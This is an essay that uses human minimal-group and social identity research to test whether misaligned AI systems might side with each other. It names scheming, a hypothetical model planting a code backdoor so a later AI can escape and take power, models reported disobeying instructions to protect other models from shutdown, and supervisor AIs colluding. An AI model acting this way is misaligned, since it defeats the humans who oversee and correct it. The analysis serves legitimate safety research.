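# Human social identity research as an analogy for solidarity among AI systems

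## The argument that AI systems might side with each other because they are AI

People tend to treat members of their own group better than outsiders, often even when almost nothing defines the group. Psychologists call the group a person identifies with the in-group, and the group they contrast it with the out-group. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have asked whether AI systems could come to favor each other in the same way, siding together against people simply because they are all AI, even if they want quite different things.

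The systems are mostly language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues from a very large body of mostly human writing. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, work through several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misalignment as one factor that makes loss of control more likely. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it would take extreme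 sacrifices or be impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

### Why one AI might help another

Suppose a developer uses a misaligned model to write software. The model is too weak to escape the developer's control, but it could leave a backdoor (a hidden way in) in code that a much later model will work with. The later model could use the backdoor to escape and take power. But suppose the earlier model's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the later model's goal is to make staples, and the earlier model can't change that. Planting the backdoor would risk discovery, and if the plan worked, the result would be a world full of staples, so the earlier model seems to have no reason to do it.

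Carlsmith (2023) discusses a very similar case in *Scheming AIs*. He uses the term "scheming" for AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later, "for themselves or other AIs". In the standard account, a schemer behaves well so that training doesn't change its goals, and it expects that a system with the same or similar goals will eventually gain power. The backdoor case doesn't fit this account, because the system that gains power has different goals. Carlsmith suggests three reasons the earlier model might help anyway.

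The earlier model might help because it expects the later one, after taking over, to use some of its power for the earlier model's goals. This deal is hard to enforce, because the later model may not exist yet when the earlier one has to decide, and once it has escaped it can keep everything. Carlsmith discusses two possible solutions, both from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the two AIs can interact, one might inspect the other's code and find a binding commitment to share. For today's neural networks, this would require that a model can rewrite its own weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to contain such a commitment, and that somebody has learned to read weights well enough to check it. If the AIs cannot interact, the earlier model might help only because it predicts that the later one will share, and the later one might share because it understands that the help depended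 on that prediction. Decision theorists discuss a similar puzzle in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay once safe in town. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that AIs could do such things, at least AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people.

The two models may instead want much the same thing, since they probably have similar architectures and overlapping training data. If the earlier model cares about some data structure X, it may be confident that the later one will too, and then helping the later model is a way of getting more X. The AIs' values only need to be closer to each other than to human values. Carlsmith expects this by default, but he adds that different training could drive AI motivations apart, perhaps further than people are used to seeing among humans.

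The last of the three stories is the only one that describes solidarity. The earlier model might have "some kind of intrinsic loyalty towards AIs as a group" and want AIs to hold power just because they are AIs. It would then plant the backdoor even for an AI whose goal was to make staples, without sharing that goal or being promised anything in return.

Carlsmith mainly suggests that AIs might feel such a loyalty because people often sort themselves into tribes "on the basis of very broad kinds of similarity", sometimes with no clear idea of what further goals the tribe stands for, and perhaps AIs will too. He also mentions that AIs might converge on a moral view that treats the liberation of AIs as good in itself. That would produce similar behaviour, but the view does not depend on seeing oneself as a member of the group. Humans can hold it too, just as many people who campaigned against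 slavery had never been slaves.

Carlsmith gives two cautions about this argument. First, it assumes that a misaligned AI will have one quite specific goal, loyalty to AIs as a group, and he asks why anyone should single that goal out from very many others. Much of the ordinary case for worrying about scheming doesn't require guessing the AI's goal, because power is useful for almost any ambitious goal. Second, reasoning from people to AIs risks anthropomorphism, unless someone can explain why whatever causes the behaviour in people would also be present in AIs.

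Carlsmith softens the first caution a little. Training might push a model towards whatever goal makes it play along, because playing along earns high scores, and in that case a peculiar goal is less surprising. But many peculiar goals would have this effect, including his own example of an AI that plays along because it wants its designers to get raises. The alternative stories that worry him most are similar values and coordination between AIs, and he doesn't include loyalty among them.

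Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris reach the same problem from the other side in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). They ask what would have to be true for a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over itself to get anything out of a takeover by its successors. A successor has to win, or put its own successor on track to win, and the winner has to be willing to further the earlier AI's goals. They see three ways to meet the latter condition, and have doubts about all of them:

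- The goals might converge by default. But if each AI cares mainly about itself, then even two AIs with identical training want different things, and a developer can vary the training between generations to make a match less likely.
- The winner might reward past help. They guess that this is generally less promising for the earlier AI than trading with humans, since it cannot agree terms in advance with a successor.
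- The earlier AI might shape its successor's training. It would have to do this covertly, and its developer has just failed at the same task in the open.

The list leaves out loyalty to AIs as such. An AI with that loyalty could want another AI to win even if the victory did nothing for its own goals, so solidarity would supply a motive where the listed ones don't apply. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously even if it looks unlikely.

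### What counts as solidarity

In 2026, researchers at two University of California campuses reported that models had disobeyed instructions in order to keep other models from being shut down. Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers as saying the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations are very different, because a general aversion to harming agents would also protect people.

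A *thin category* is one whose members share little beyond the label, such as people born on a Tuesday. They have no common goals or history and no dealings with one another. *In-group favouritism* means treating members of one's own category better than others, whether or not this requires a sacrifice. For example, a manager born on a Tuesday shows favouritism by choosing the applicant who was also born on a Tuesday over an equally good one who wasn't, even though the manager loses nothing by it.

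*Solidarity* means supporting one's category when doing so harms one's own interests or goals. A worker whose job and pay are secure shows solidarity by giving up a month's wages to strike for colleagues in another department. Everyday usage is broader. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), following the philosopher Rainer Forst, describes solidarity as a willingness to act with others to whom one has a special bond through "shared identity or common cause". The question about AI requires us to separate shared identity from common cause, because a common cause gives an AI a reason to help that has nothing to do with being an AI.

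Two people have *shared values* when they want the same outcome. Two strangers who donate to save the same wetland share values, and each is glad of the other's success without feeling any bond. An *alliance* is cooperation between parties with different aims because each expects to gain. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), gives the example of colonisers from rival nations who coordinated against native tribes despite their nations' long history of bloodshed. Alliances can be very effective and last a long time, but only while each party benefits.

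In the backdoor case, two questions separate the possible motives.

| The earlier model's motive | Would it help a later model with quite different goals? | Would it help if it expected nothing back? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | No | Yes |
| Alliance | Yes | No |
| Solidarity | Yes | Yes |

A single act of help is therefore weak evidence of its motive. An observer has to know what the other AI wanted and what the helper stood to gain. Carlsmith notes that an AI's willingness to give up its own goals to advance AI takeover would also be a sign of its motive, because an AI scheming to protect those goals would never do so. An AI that did not care whether its goals survived might, for instance, fake a misleading kind of misalignment that leads its developer never to deploy any AI with those goals.

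### The argument in four premises

Carlsmith only gestures at the comparison with human tribes. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. People favour members of categories that share almost nothing.
2. They do so even when their interests diverge and the favour costs them something.
3. What produces this in people also operates in AI systems.
4. The category that AI systems would act on is "AI".

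The conclusion is that a misaligned AI would value other AIs' power whatever those AIs' goals.

Premise 1 seems the safest, since psychologists have found favouritism between strangers who shared only an arbitrary label. By itself, it would explain only a model that picks another AI when it has no other reason to choose, as the Tuesday-born manager does, and that is not a reason to fear a takeover.

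The argument then depends on premise 2, and how strong a preference for AIs it requires depends on how much the earlier model loses by helping. If the model could plant the backdoor with no risk of discovery, a faint preference might be enough. Usually, though, it has something to lose. The developer may catch the model and retrain it. Giving power to the staple-maker also takes it away from everyone else, including humans who might have been willing to give the earlier model something. Stastny and colleagues guess that most things a misaligned AI might want would be unrelated to human values rather than opposed to them, so the main obstacle to satisfying such an AI would be the resources required. An AI that wants a modest supply of paperclips could well do better under human control than under a rival AI. Siding with the rival would then be a real sacrifice, like the striking worker's,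 so the human evidence has to show people making such sacrifices for a shared label and not only for friends, neighbours or a cause they believe in.

Carlsmith's worry about anthropomorphism applies to Premise 3. If people favour their own because their ancestors lived in small bands and depended on one another, nothing in the training of a language model obviously corresponds to that. But a language model learns from human writing, and it may pick up the same habit from the text. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of how models weigh the opinions of other agents, names training text as the most likely source of the in-group bias it measured, because that text contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. This is the sort of explanation Carlsmith asks for, but it is limited. A model that learned group loyalty from human writing would also have read about defectors,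 strike-breakers and civil wars, and it might have learned how people talk about groups rather than acquired a motive strong enough to override its goals.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the question already refers to "AIs" as one group. But a model belongs to many categories. It comes from one developer's model family, it may work as a coder or an auditor, and it may be on a team with people. An AI that was strongly loyal to its own model family would hinder any general union of AIs, much as strong national loyalties have often hindered international ones. A model might even identify with humans, since "we" means people in most of the text it learned from. So the first three premises could all be true and AI systems could still be divided.

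The premises also fall slightly short of the conclusion, because treating members of a group well is different from wanting them to rule. A graduate may give money to fellow graduates of the same university for decades and still strongly oppose a government made up of them. The argument leads to a takeover only if an AI's loyalty extends to helping other AIs gain power, even those whose plans it would otherwise dislike.

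Whether the argument works matters both for using AIs to supervise each other and for striking bargains with them. Some companies already have one AI agent supervise another and assess its work, as Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, and this is only useful if the supervisor reports what it finds. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as the AIs' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. That is a good answer to collusion through deals, which the parties have to arrange and then trust, but a weaker answer to solidarity, because a loyal supervisor can approve bad work without arranging anything. Solidarity could also prevent humans from striking bargains with some of the AIs. Stastny and colleagues propose paying early misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment,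 and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the related hope that AIs might report on other copies of a model in return for payment. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) starts with the worst case for such offers, in which all humans act as one player, all AIs act as another, and each side values every additional unit of resources equally. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so there is nothing to trade. Finnveden thinks the prospects are much better if the AIs have different values and coordinate badly, since humans may then be able to offer one of them more than its fellow AIs can. Solidarity would remove that opportunity, because a sufficiently loyal AI would turn down the human offer even when the offer was better for its own goals.

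## What a bare label does to people

The argument's first premise is that people favour members of their own category even when those members share almost nothing. This is hard to test cleanly in everyday life, because members of real categories share much more than a label. Two supporters of the same football club also share songs, memories and probably a city. Psychologists who want to study the label by itself therefore have to invent groups. A *minimal group* is an experimental group based on an arbitrary label, whose members have no contact with each other, no shared history and no material stake.

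If a label alone affects how people treat each other, the effect may be too small for a modest sample to detect. *Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologists Rabbie and Horwitz randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who had never met into "green" and "blue" groups of four. Some of the children learned that a coin toss would decide which group received new transistor radios, and these children rated members of their own group more favourably. Children who had only a colour in common showed no such bias at first, but a statistically significant difference appeared when Rabbie and Horwitz later enlarged this comparison group.

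In experiments by Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, a bare label was enough to produce favouritism, which he had not expected. According to Bourhis and Gagnon, in *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, Tajfel and his colleagues designed their groups as a neutral starting point, at which people would share equally. They had planned to add factors such as rivalry, threat or a conflict of interest one at a time, to find the point at which favouritism began.

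### The Bristol experiments

Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament published two experiments in 1971. Sixty-four boys aged 14 and 15 took part in the first, in groups of eight. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* notes that they all came from the same year and "house" of one school, so they already knew each other to some extent. The experimenters projected dots onto a screen, asked the boys to guess the number, and then told each boy in private whether he belonged with the overestimators or the underestimators. They had assigned these labels at random, but the boys believed that their guesses had decided them.

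The other experiment used paintings instead of dots. Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination (DP IB Psychology)*, reports 48 participants, again boys of 14 and 15 from a Bristol state school, in three sets of 16. They looked at slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and said which they liked. The experimenters then told each boy that his taste had put him in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, but the assignment was again random.

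From here on, both experiments worked the same way. Each boy sat alone with a booklet, and on every page he divided money between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, as in "member 74 of the Klee group". He did not know which of his schoolmates were in his group, so he could not reward a friend or punish someone he disliked. He could never give money to himself.

The page showed a payoff matrix, a row of boxes each containing two payments, and he had to pick one box. JoVE's *Creating the Minimal Group Paradigm*, a teaching protocol based on the 1971 paper, explains that because this situation removes self-interest and past conflict, any favouritism must come from dividing people into "us" and "them". The JoVE version uses each of its six matrices for three kinds of pair: two recipients from the chooser's own group, two from the other group, or one from each. The same-group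 pairs give a baseline, since a chooser cannot favour Klee when both recipients are Klee boys.

### Working through a matrix

In one of the matrices that Brown reprints, different motives favor different choices. A boy saw only the first two rows below. The other two show the total payment in each box and the Kandinsky boy's payment minus the Klee boy's.

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
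|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 74 (Klee) | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Member 44 (Kandinsky) | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Total paid out | 44 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 29 | 26 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Kandinsky lead over Klee | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the chooser is in the Kandinsky group. If he wants the boys to take as much money as possible from the experimenters, he should pick box 1, which pays out 44 in total. Psychologists call this maximum joint profit. If he only cares how much his fellow Kandinsky boy gets, he should also pick box 1, because 19 is the highest number in that boy's row. This is maximum in-group profit. A boy who wants to be fair picks box 7, where both recipients get 13.

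The chooser would go to the far right only if he wanted his group to beat the other by as much as possible. In box 13 the Kandinsky boy gets 7 and the Klee boy gets 1, the largest lead the Kandinsky group can have. But this is also the Kandinsky boy's worst result on the page, 12 points less than he would get in box 1. A chooser who moves to the right therefore gives up some of his own group's money to increase its lead. Psychologists call this strategy maximum difference.

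The boys in the Kandinsky group chose, on average, between box 7 and box 8. These choices gave their fellow member 12 or 13 points when he could have had 19, and gave the two recipients together about 20 points less than the experimenters were willing to pay.

This average is ambiguous on its own because it is very close to the equal split, so fair-minded boys would have produced nearly the same number. The experimenters therefore used each matrix at least twice, swapping the two group names the second time. When the top row belongs to a Kandinsky boy and the bottom row to a Klee boy, box 1 offers the largest total, the largest payment to a Kandinsky chooser's fellow member and the largest lead for his group. A boy who cares about the total, or about his own group's absolute profit, picks box 1 in both versions, and a perfectly fair boy picks box 7 in both. Only a boy who wants his group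 to be ahead has a reason to choose a different box when the names are swapped, so the size of the shift measures how much the lead matters to him.

Another matrix shows ordinary favouritism more clearly because every box adds up to 23, so the boys could only choose how to split a fixed sum. The boxes run from 18 and 5 at one end to 5 and 18 at the other, and the two fairest split the sum 12 to 11. Most of the boys favoured their own group. The average choice lay between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10, about a third of the way from an even split to the greatest possible favouritism of 18 to 5.

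In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), Tajfel and John Turner concluded from the whole series of experiments that participants cared more about their group's lead over the other group than about its absolute profit. Participants also came closer to giving out the largest possible total when they divided money between two members of their own group than when they divided it between two members of the other group. They gave the out-group less even when giving more would have taken nothing from the in-group.

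This complicates the comparison with AI. The loyalty Carlsmith imagines is a wish for AIs to hold power, which could be seen as generosity towards one's own kind. The boys' choices look more like competition, because they made their own side poorer to keep it ahead. That motive would do little to explain an AI that wanted other AIs to have plenty, but it fits a struggle over power rather well, because power largely means having more than the other side.

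### Groups made openly at random

The painting experiment has a weakness. A boy who hears that member 44 also likes Kandinsky may favour him because the two seem alike, rather than because they belong to the same group. Even "overestimator" could suggest something about a person's character. The categories were trivial, but the boys believed they reflected a real similarity.

Billig and Tajfel removed that similarity in 1973 by telling participants that chance alone had decided the groups. Tajfel and Turner report that the favouritism remained. In another condition, participants learned that they resembled or differed from the recipients but heard nothing about groups. Random groups produced more discrimination than similarity did. This is the most important early result for premise 1, because people grouped at random share nothing except their assignment to the group.

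In 1974, the psychologists Gerard and Hoyt suggested instead that the participants were trying to do what the experimenter seemed to want. An adult had divided the boys into groups and handed out booklets that named the groups on every page, without saying what the exercise was about. The boys might reasonably have concluded that they were supposed to take sides. If so, the experiments show little about loyalty. A boy who favours the Kandinsky group to please an experimenter has no attachment to the group, and he would presumably stop once nobody seemed to expect it.

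Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the "right" way to behave, and that the very few who had guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. They also argued that, even if the boys were following a hint, the criticism does not explain why such a faint one pushed them towards competition. The boys could as easily have read the situation as an invitation to be fair, or to work together to get as much money as possible from the experimenters.

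The reports are weaker evidence than they may seem. Bourhis and Gagnon mention that people in these studies usually overestimate how often they chose the largest total, so they do not describe their own choices very accurately. The argument about hints is better, but on that argument boys may still have learned from their surroundings that groups are meant to compete. If they did, the experiments measure a habit taught by a culture as much as a basic feature of the human mind. Premise 1 holds either way, because it only concerns what people do. The source of the habit matters a great deal for premise 3, which concerns whether the same cause operates in AI systems.

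### How large and how reliable the effect is

Tajfel's popular account of the work, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, appeared in Scientific American in 1970 with the summary that "the mere fact of division into groups is enough to trigger discriminatory behavior". The claim that this effect exists has held up well. According to Brown, researchers had repeated the finding more than 20 times by the early 1980s, in several countries and with many kinds of participant. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas review the later evidence and judge the effect to be relatively reliable.

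The best evidence that this favouritism isn't limited to English schoolboys comes from a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, who ran minimal group experiments in 20 countries and found it in every one, though the amount varied. Measures of a society's individualism and of its uncertainty, such as how effective its government is, helped predict how much people discriminated, sometimes in the opposite direction to what earlier theories had implied. Falk and colleagues had already found in 2014 that participants in the United States favoured their own group more than participants in Japan did. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues still regard the older literature as lopsided, because most of it rests on white, middle-class university students in rich countries. They also point to another cross-cultural study, for which Yang and colleagues registered their method in advance in 2024.

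The effect is more reliable than it is large. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled a large number of experiments and found a small to medium difference between how people treated members of their own group and outsiders. It included natural groups such as nationalities as well as invented ones, and it looked at decisions in which helping meant giving something up, so its figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect in Tajfel's task. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual choices spread around their average. If choices follow a bell curve, an effect in that range means that one randomly chosen person's treatment of an insider will be better than another's treatment of an outsider between 56% and 64% of the time. Without favouritism,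 the figure would be 50%.

An effect of this size is easy to see in the average of a few hundred decisions but almost useless for predicting any one of them. A developer who asks whether a particular model will protect another AI wants to predict a single decision, or a handful.

A random label is enough to produce some favouritism, but fairly mild changes in how the experimenter frames it can raise or lower the amount. Pechar and Kranton analysed more than four decades of minimal group studies in 2017. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues' summary, their most consistent finding concerns *salience*, the degree to which people are actually using a category when they judge or decide. Favouritism grew when participants thought they had chosen their group, felt that its members would share a common fate, or had been primed to think about loyalty or competition. It shrank when the priming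 emphasised equality.

### Fairness, harms and weak groups

Summaries of this research tend to leave out how fair people are. Bourhis and Gagnon report that participants are usually drawn somewhat more strongly to equal shares than to favouritism. The typical participant compromises, giving the in-group a bit more than the out-group but stopping well short of the extreme, as the boys did with their 14 to 9 split. People seldom choose the largest combined total, although that would earn the most for all the participants together.

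Several researchers found a second limit, which is that people discriminate less when they hand out unpleasant things than when they hand out benefits. Psychologists call this difference the positive-negative asymmetry. Most of the experiments used benefits, usually money or points. In 1996, Otten and colleagues adapted the matrices so that participants distributed unpleasant things, such as burdens or punishments, and could favour their own group by giving outsiders the larger share.

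The evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. Pechar and Kranton found a few studies that confirmed it and others that found no such pattern, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it. Whether or not the asymmetry holds, minimal-group research has a related gap. Bourhis and Gagnon describe a strategy of giving the out-group as little as possible, regardless of the effect on the in-group, and link it to civil war and to apartheid in South Africa. They write that researchers using minimal groups have neither observed nor explored it. Balliet and colleagues similarly found that the difference in cooperation came from people being kinder to insiders, not harsher to outsiders. An AI that helped another AI take over would seriously harm humans, and no experiment with minimal groups has shown a bare label leading people to do anything comparable.

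Power and status also affect favouritism. In a study published in 1991, Sachdev and Bourhis randomly assigned students in Ontario to groups that differed in power, status and size. Members of dominant groups favoured their own side more and shared equally less. A small elite with high status abandoned fairness altogether, while students in a small group with low status and little power gave more to the other group than to their own. In a 1985 experiment, the same researchers varied only how much power each group had over the payments. Groups with 30% of the power still favoured themselves, but groups with no power showed no favouritism and preferred equal shares and the largest combined payment.

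AI systems under a developer's control resemble these subordinate groups more than the dominant ones. If the human pattern carried over, they would probably show little favouritism at present, and perhaps some deference towards people. That would be poor evidence of how they would behave later. Bourhis and Gagnon suggest that equal shares and a large total were the best policy for people who had no control over the outcome. Groups with even a minority of the power behaved quite differently.

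One further experiment bears on premise 4, which says that AI systems would act on the category "AI". Nearly all the classic studies use exactly two groups. *The minimal group paradigm*, a comparison of two groups with three, found no discrimination when people were divided into three. It suggests that having two groups encourages people to contrast "us" with "them", and that a third group makes the contrast less clear. The paper describes this work as preliminary and notes that real groups do discriminate against several others at once. If the suggestion is right, a bare label may have less effect on an AI system that sees a project as models from three developers and staff from several companies than on one that sees only "AIs and humans".

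### Who pays for the favour

All the evidence so far supports premise 1. People in many countries favour strangers who share only a label with them, even when they know the label is random. The favouritism is modest, and it competes with a strong preference for fairness.

Premise 2 says that people do this even when they lose something by it. The Bristol experiments did not test that, because Tajfel and his colleagues deliberately did not allow a boy to award money to himself. If he could have, nobody would have been able to separate loyalty from greed. What he wrote in his booklet could not directly change his own earnings, which depended on what other boys wrote in theirs. He might have hoped that members of his group would favour him in turn, which is one of the competing explanations for the effect, but favouring them cost him no money.

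The Kandinsky boys gave up six or seven points for the sake of a lead over the Klee group, but those points belonged to member 44, who had no say in the matter. Accounts of the experiments often speak of sacrifice, which makes this easy to miss. Like the Tuesday-born manager, the chooser had nothing of his own to lose, whereas the misaligned model that plants a backdoor for a staple-maker does. The experiments don't show whether any of the boys would have given up his own pocket money for another admirer of Kandinsky.

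## Why a bare label moves people

A boy assigned to the Kandinsky group in the Bristol experiments may have favoured his group because he cared how it did, or because he hoped that its other members were favouring him. Both motives lead to the same choices in the booklet, and psychologists have spent decades trying to tell them apart.

The cause matters for premise 3 and for whether the boys showed anything like solidarity. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) divides the explanations into those based on preferences, meaning what a person wants for insiders and outsiders, and those based on beliefs, meaning how the person expects them to behave. Someone with a preference for insiders would help them even without expecting anything back. Even a selfish person who believes insiders return favours has a reason to be generous to them, and that generosity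 is closer to an alliance.

### The wish to belong to a good group

Tajfel and Turner's explanation is social identity theory. A person's *social identity* is the part of their self-image that comes from belonging to groups. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, and that group memberships can reflect well or badly on them. So people who see a group as part of who they are want that group to look good, and it can only look good by comparison with another group.

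In the painting experiment, a boy who accepts "Kandinsky group" as a description of himself wants his group to compare well with the Klee group. Money is the only thing on the page he can compare them by. Giving 19 points to a Kandinsky boy compares badly with 25 for a Klee boy, while 7 against 1 puts his group clearly ahead. The theory therefore explains why boys gave up some of their own group's money to keep it ahead, which was the oddest result from Bristol. A boy who was only trading favours would have had more reason to give his fellow member all 19 points.

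Tajfel and Turner don't expect every label to have this effect. People must see the membership as part of who they are, the situation must allow them to compare the groups, and the other group must be one worth comparing themselves with. Turner and Brown tested the last condition in 1976. Children divided payments between their own group and another group, which the experimenters had made either relevant or irrelevant to judging how well the children's own group had performed. The children cared most about how much more their own group got than the other, and they were less fair to relevant groups. If they had only wanted money, they should have treated both kinds of group alike. On some other measures, however, they discriminated more against relevant groups than irrelevant ones when the rewards were high, but less when the rewards were low.

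In another of Turner's studies, 144 male students discussed an issue in groups of three, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rated their own group's work and another group's. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence was important for them, showed more bias than science students, who did not. The theory predicts this result if people mainly want to win at things that matter to their self-image.

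More recent work casts some doubt on how competitive people are. Halevy and colleagues, whose work Everett and colleagues review, let players contribute to either of two pools. Both pools helped the player's own group by the same amount, but one also took money from the other group. Players strongly preferred the harmless pool. They wanted their group to do well but mostly passed up the chance to increase its lead by hurting the other group.

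Social identity theory also has trouble with its central motive. If people discriminate to feel good about themselves, then discriminating should raise their self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem should discriminate more. Psychologists call these two predictions the self-esteem hypothesis. *Social identity theory's self-esteem hypothesis* (Rubin and Hewstone, 1998) reviewed more than 40 studies and found no convincing evidence for the hypothesis as a whole. The first prediction has more support than the second.

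Rubin and Hewstone thought that researchers had often measured the wrong thing. A typical questionnaire asks how much people like themselves in general, but the theory is about how someone feels at a particular moment about belonging to a particular group. A boy who has just put the Kandinsky group ahead may feel better about belonging to it without thinking any better of himself as a person. This is a fair defence, but while better measurements might show that favouring one's group raises this kind of self-esteem, they would not establish that people favour their group for that reason.

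Turner did not regard the self-esteem hypothesis as part of the theory. He and Penny Oakes objected to treating the wish for a good social identity as a built-in drive towards prejudice, because what people take pride in depends on their values. Members of a group that prides itself on fairness could distinguish their group by being fair. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, observes that others have elaborated, reinterpreted and occasionally misinterpreted these ideas. With so many versions, it is hard to say which results would count against the theory.

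Social identity theory does not predict unconditional loyalty. When a group gives its members little to be proud of, Tajfel and Turner expect them to try either to leave for a better group or to improve their own group's standing.

### From "I" to "we"

Turner and colleagues set out a second theory, self-categorization theory, in 1987. It explains when people think of themselves as group members in the first place. The same woman can think of herself as an individual, as a nurse or as a human being. When "nurse" is the salient category, she sees herself as interchangeable with other nurses and pays less attention to what makes her different from them. Turner called this depersonalization, by which he meant a shift from one way of defining oneself to another, not a loss of self.

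Depersonalization could lead people to favour their group even when they have no wish to look good. Everett and colleagues explain that once people count their group's interests among their own, helping another member is rather like helping themselves.

Whether a category becomes salient depends partly on how well it fits the people being compared. The theory measures this with the *meta-contrast ratio*:

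meta-contrast ratio = average difference between categories ÷ average difference within categories

The higher the ratio, the more likely people are to see the categories as distinct groups. Suppose a hospital plans to close a ward, and two nurses and two doctors score the plan from 0 (strongly against) to 20 (strongly in favour). The nurses give it 2 and 4, and the doctors give it 6 and 8. The four nurse-doctor pairs differ by 4, 6, 2 and 4 points, an average of 4. The two nurses differ by 2 points, and so do the two doctors, so the average difference within the categories is 2. The ratio for "nurses and doctors" is therefore 4 ÷ 2 = 2.

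Two managers then join the meeting and score the plan 18 and 19. People at the meeting can now group everyone present as clinical staff or managers. The eight pairs made up of a clinician and a manager differ by 13.5 points on average. The six pairs of clinicians differ by 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2 points, and the managers differ by 1, so the average difference within the categories is 3. The ratio for "clinical staff and managers" is 13.5 ÷ 3 = 4.5, more than twice the ratio for nurses and doctors. The theory predicts that the nurses and doctors will now be more likely to think of themselves as "staff", even though none of them has changed their mind about the ward.

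The ratio is only part of the theory. People also bring habits and goals to a situation, so doctors and nurses who have quarrelled for years may still see two camps whatever the ratio is. A category also has to match what people expect of its members. If the managers had opposed the closure and the clinicians had supported it, the ratio could have been just as high, but the division might have made less sense to the people in the room.

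The same reasoning suggests why an arbitrary label can have an effect in minimal group experiments, where participants know almost nothing about each other except their labels. Judged by labels alone, participants differ only from members of the other group, so the ratio is as high as it can be. Learning more about the others would usually lower it, because people who share a label differ in most other ways.

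The best-known tests change which category people have in mind without changing the people. Everett and colleagues describe three experiments by Kramer and Brewer in which each player decided how much to take from a shared pool, and whatever they left benefited everyone. Players cooperated most when the experimenters drew their attention to a category that included all of them rather than to smaller groups. That fits the theory, but players who think of themselves as one group may also trust each other more to leave something in the pool, so their beliefs could explain the result as well as their preferences.

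### Expecting the favour back

Jacob Rabbie, who had run the transistor-radio experiment with Horwitz, wrote a 1989 paper with Schot and Visser arguing that Tajfel's procedure had never ruled out self-interest. All of a participant's money came from other participants, so anyone who expected people to favour their own group would see themselves as depending on fellow members. They might then favour those members in the hope that the others were doing the same. *Expected reciprocity* is the belief that members of one's own group will return favours, even favours done for other members.

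Rabbie, Schot and Visser told some participants that they would receive only what members of their own group gave them, others that they would receive only what the other group gave them, and others that they would receive what both groups gave them. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, report that participants gave most to the people they depended on, favouring the out-group when they depended on it. This is awkward for social identity theory, because everyone still had a group label and someone to compare themselves with.

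In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993), Karp, Jin and colleagues had two sets of participants divide rewards between other people. In the first set, as in the usual task, participants' own earnings depended on other people's choices. In the second, participants knew that the experimenter would pay them a fixed sum whatever anyone chose. Only the first set favoured their own group. If participants had simply cared about their group, fixing their own pay should have made no difference, because their choices still decided what its other members received.

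In this explanation, participants act out of self-interest, but they are mistaken. Everyone chooses in private, so one participant's generosity cannot make anybody else more generous. Karp and colleagues think the experiment leads people to believe, wrongly, that they can influence each other, like gamblers who throw dice harder when they want a high number.

Toshio Yamagishi, who co-wrote the paper, developed this idea into a theory called bounded generalized reciprocity, in which people treat a group as a closed system for exchanging favours. A member who helps another expects help later, perhaps from someone else in the group, and so has reason to protect their reputation within it. People act this way by habit, even in a laboratory where they can't receive help in return. Yamagishi calls the habit a "group heuristic" and argues that it can sustain itself. If most people favour their own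 group, anyone who doesn't is likely to lose out, at least while outsiders can't easily join the exchange.

A reputation only matters if somebody can judge it. Yamagishi and Mifune tested this with a dictator game, in which one player receives money and alone decides how much to give another. When both players knew each other's group, the dictators gave more to members of their own. When only the dictator knew, the favouritism disappeared. The recipient was still a fellow member, but didn't know that the dictator was one too and so had no reason to expect loyalty.

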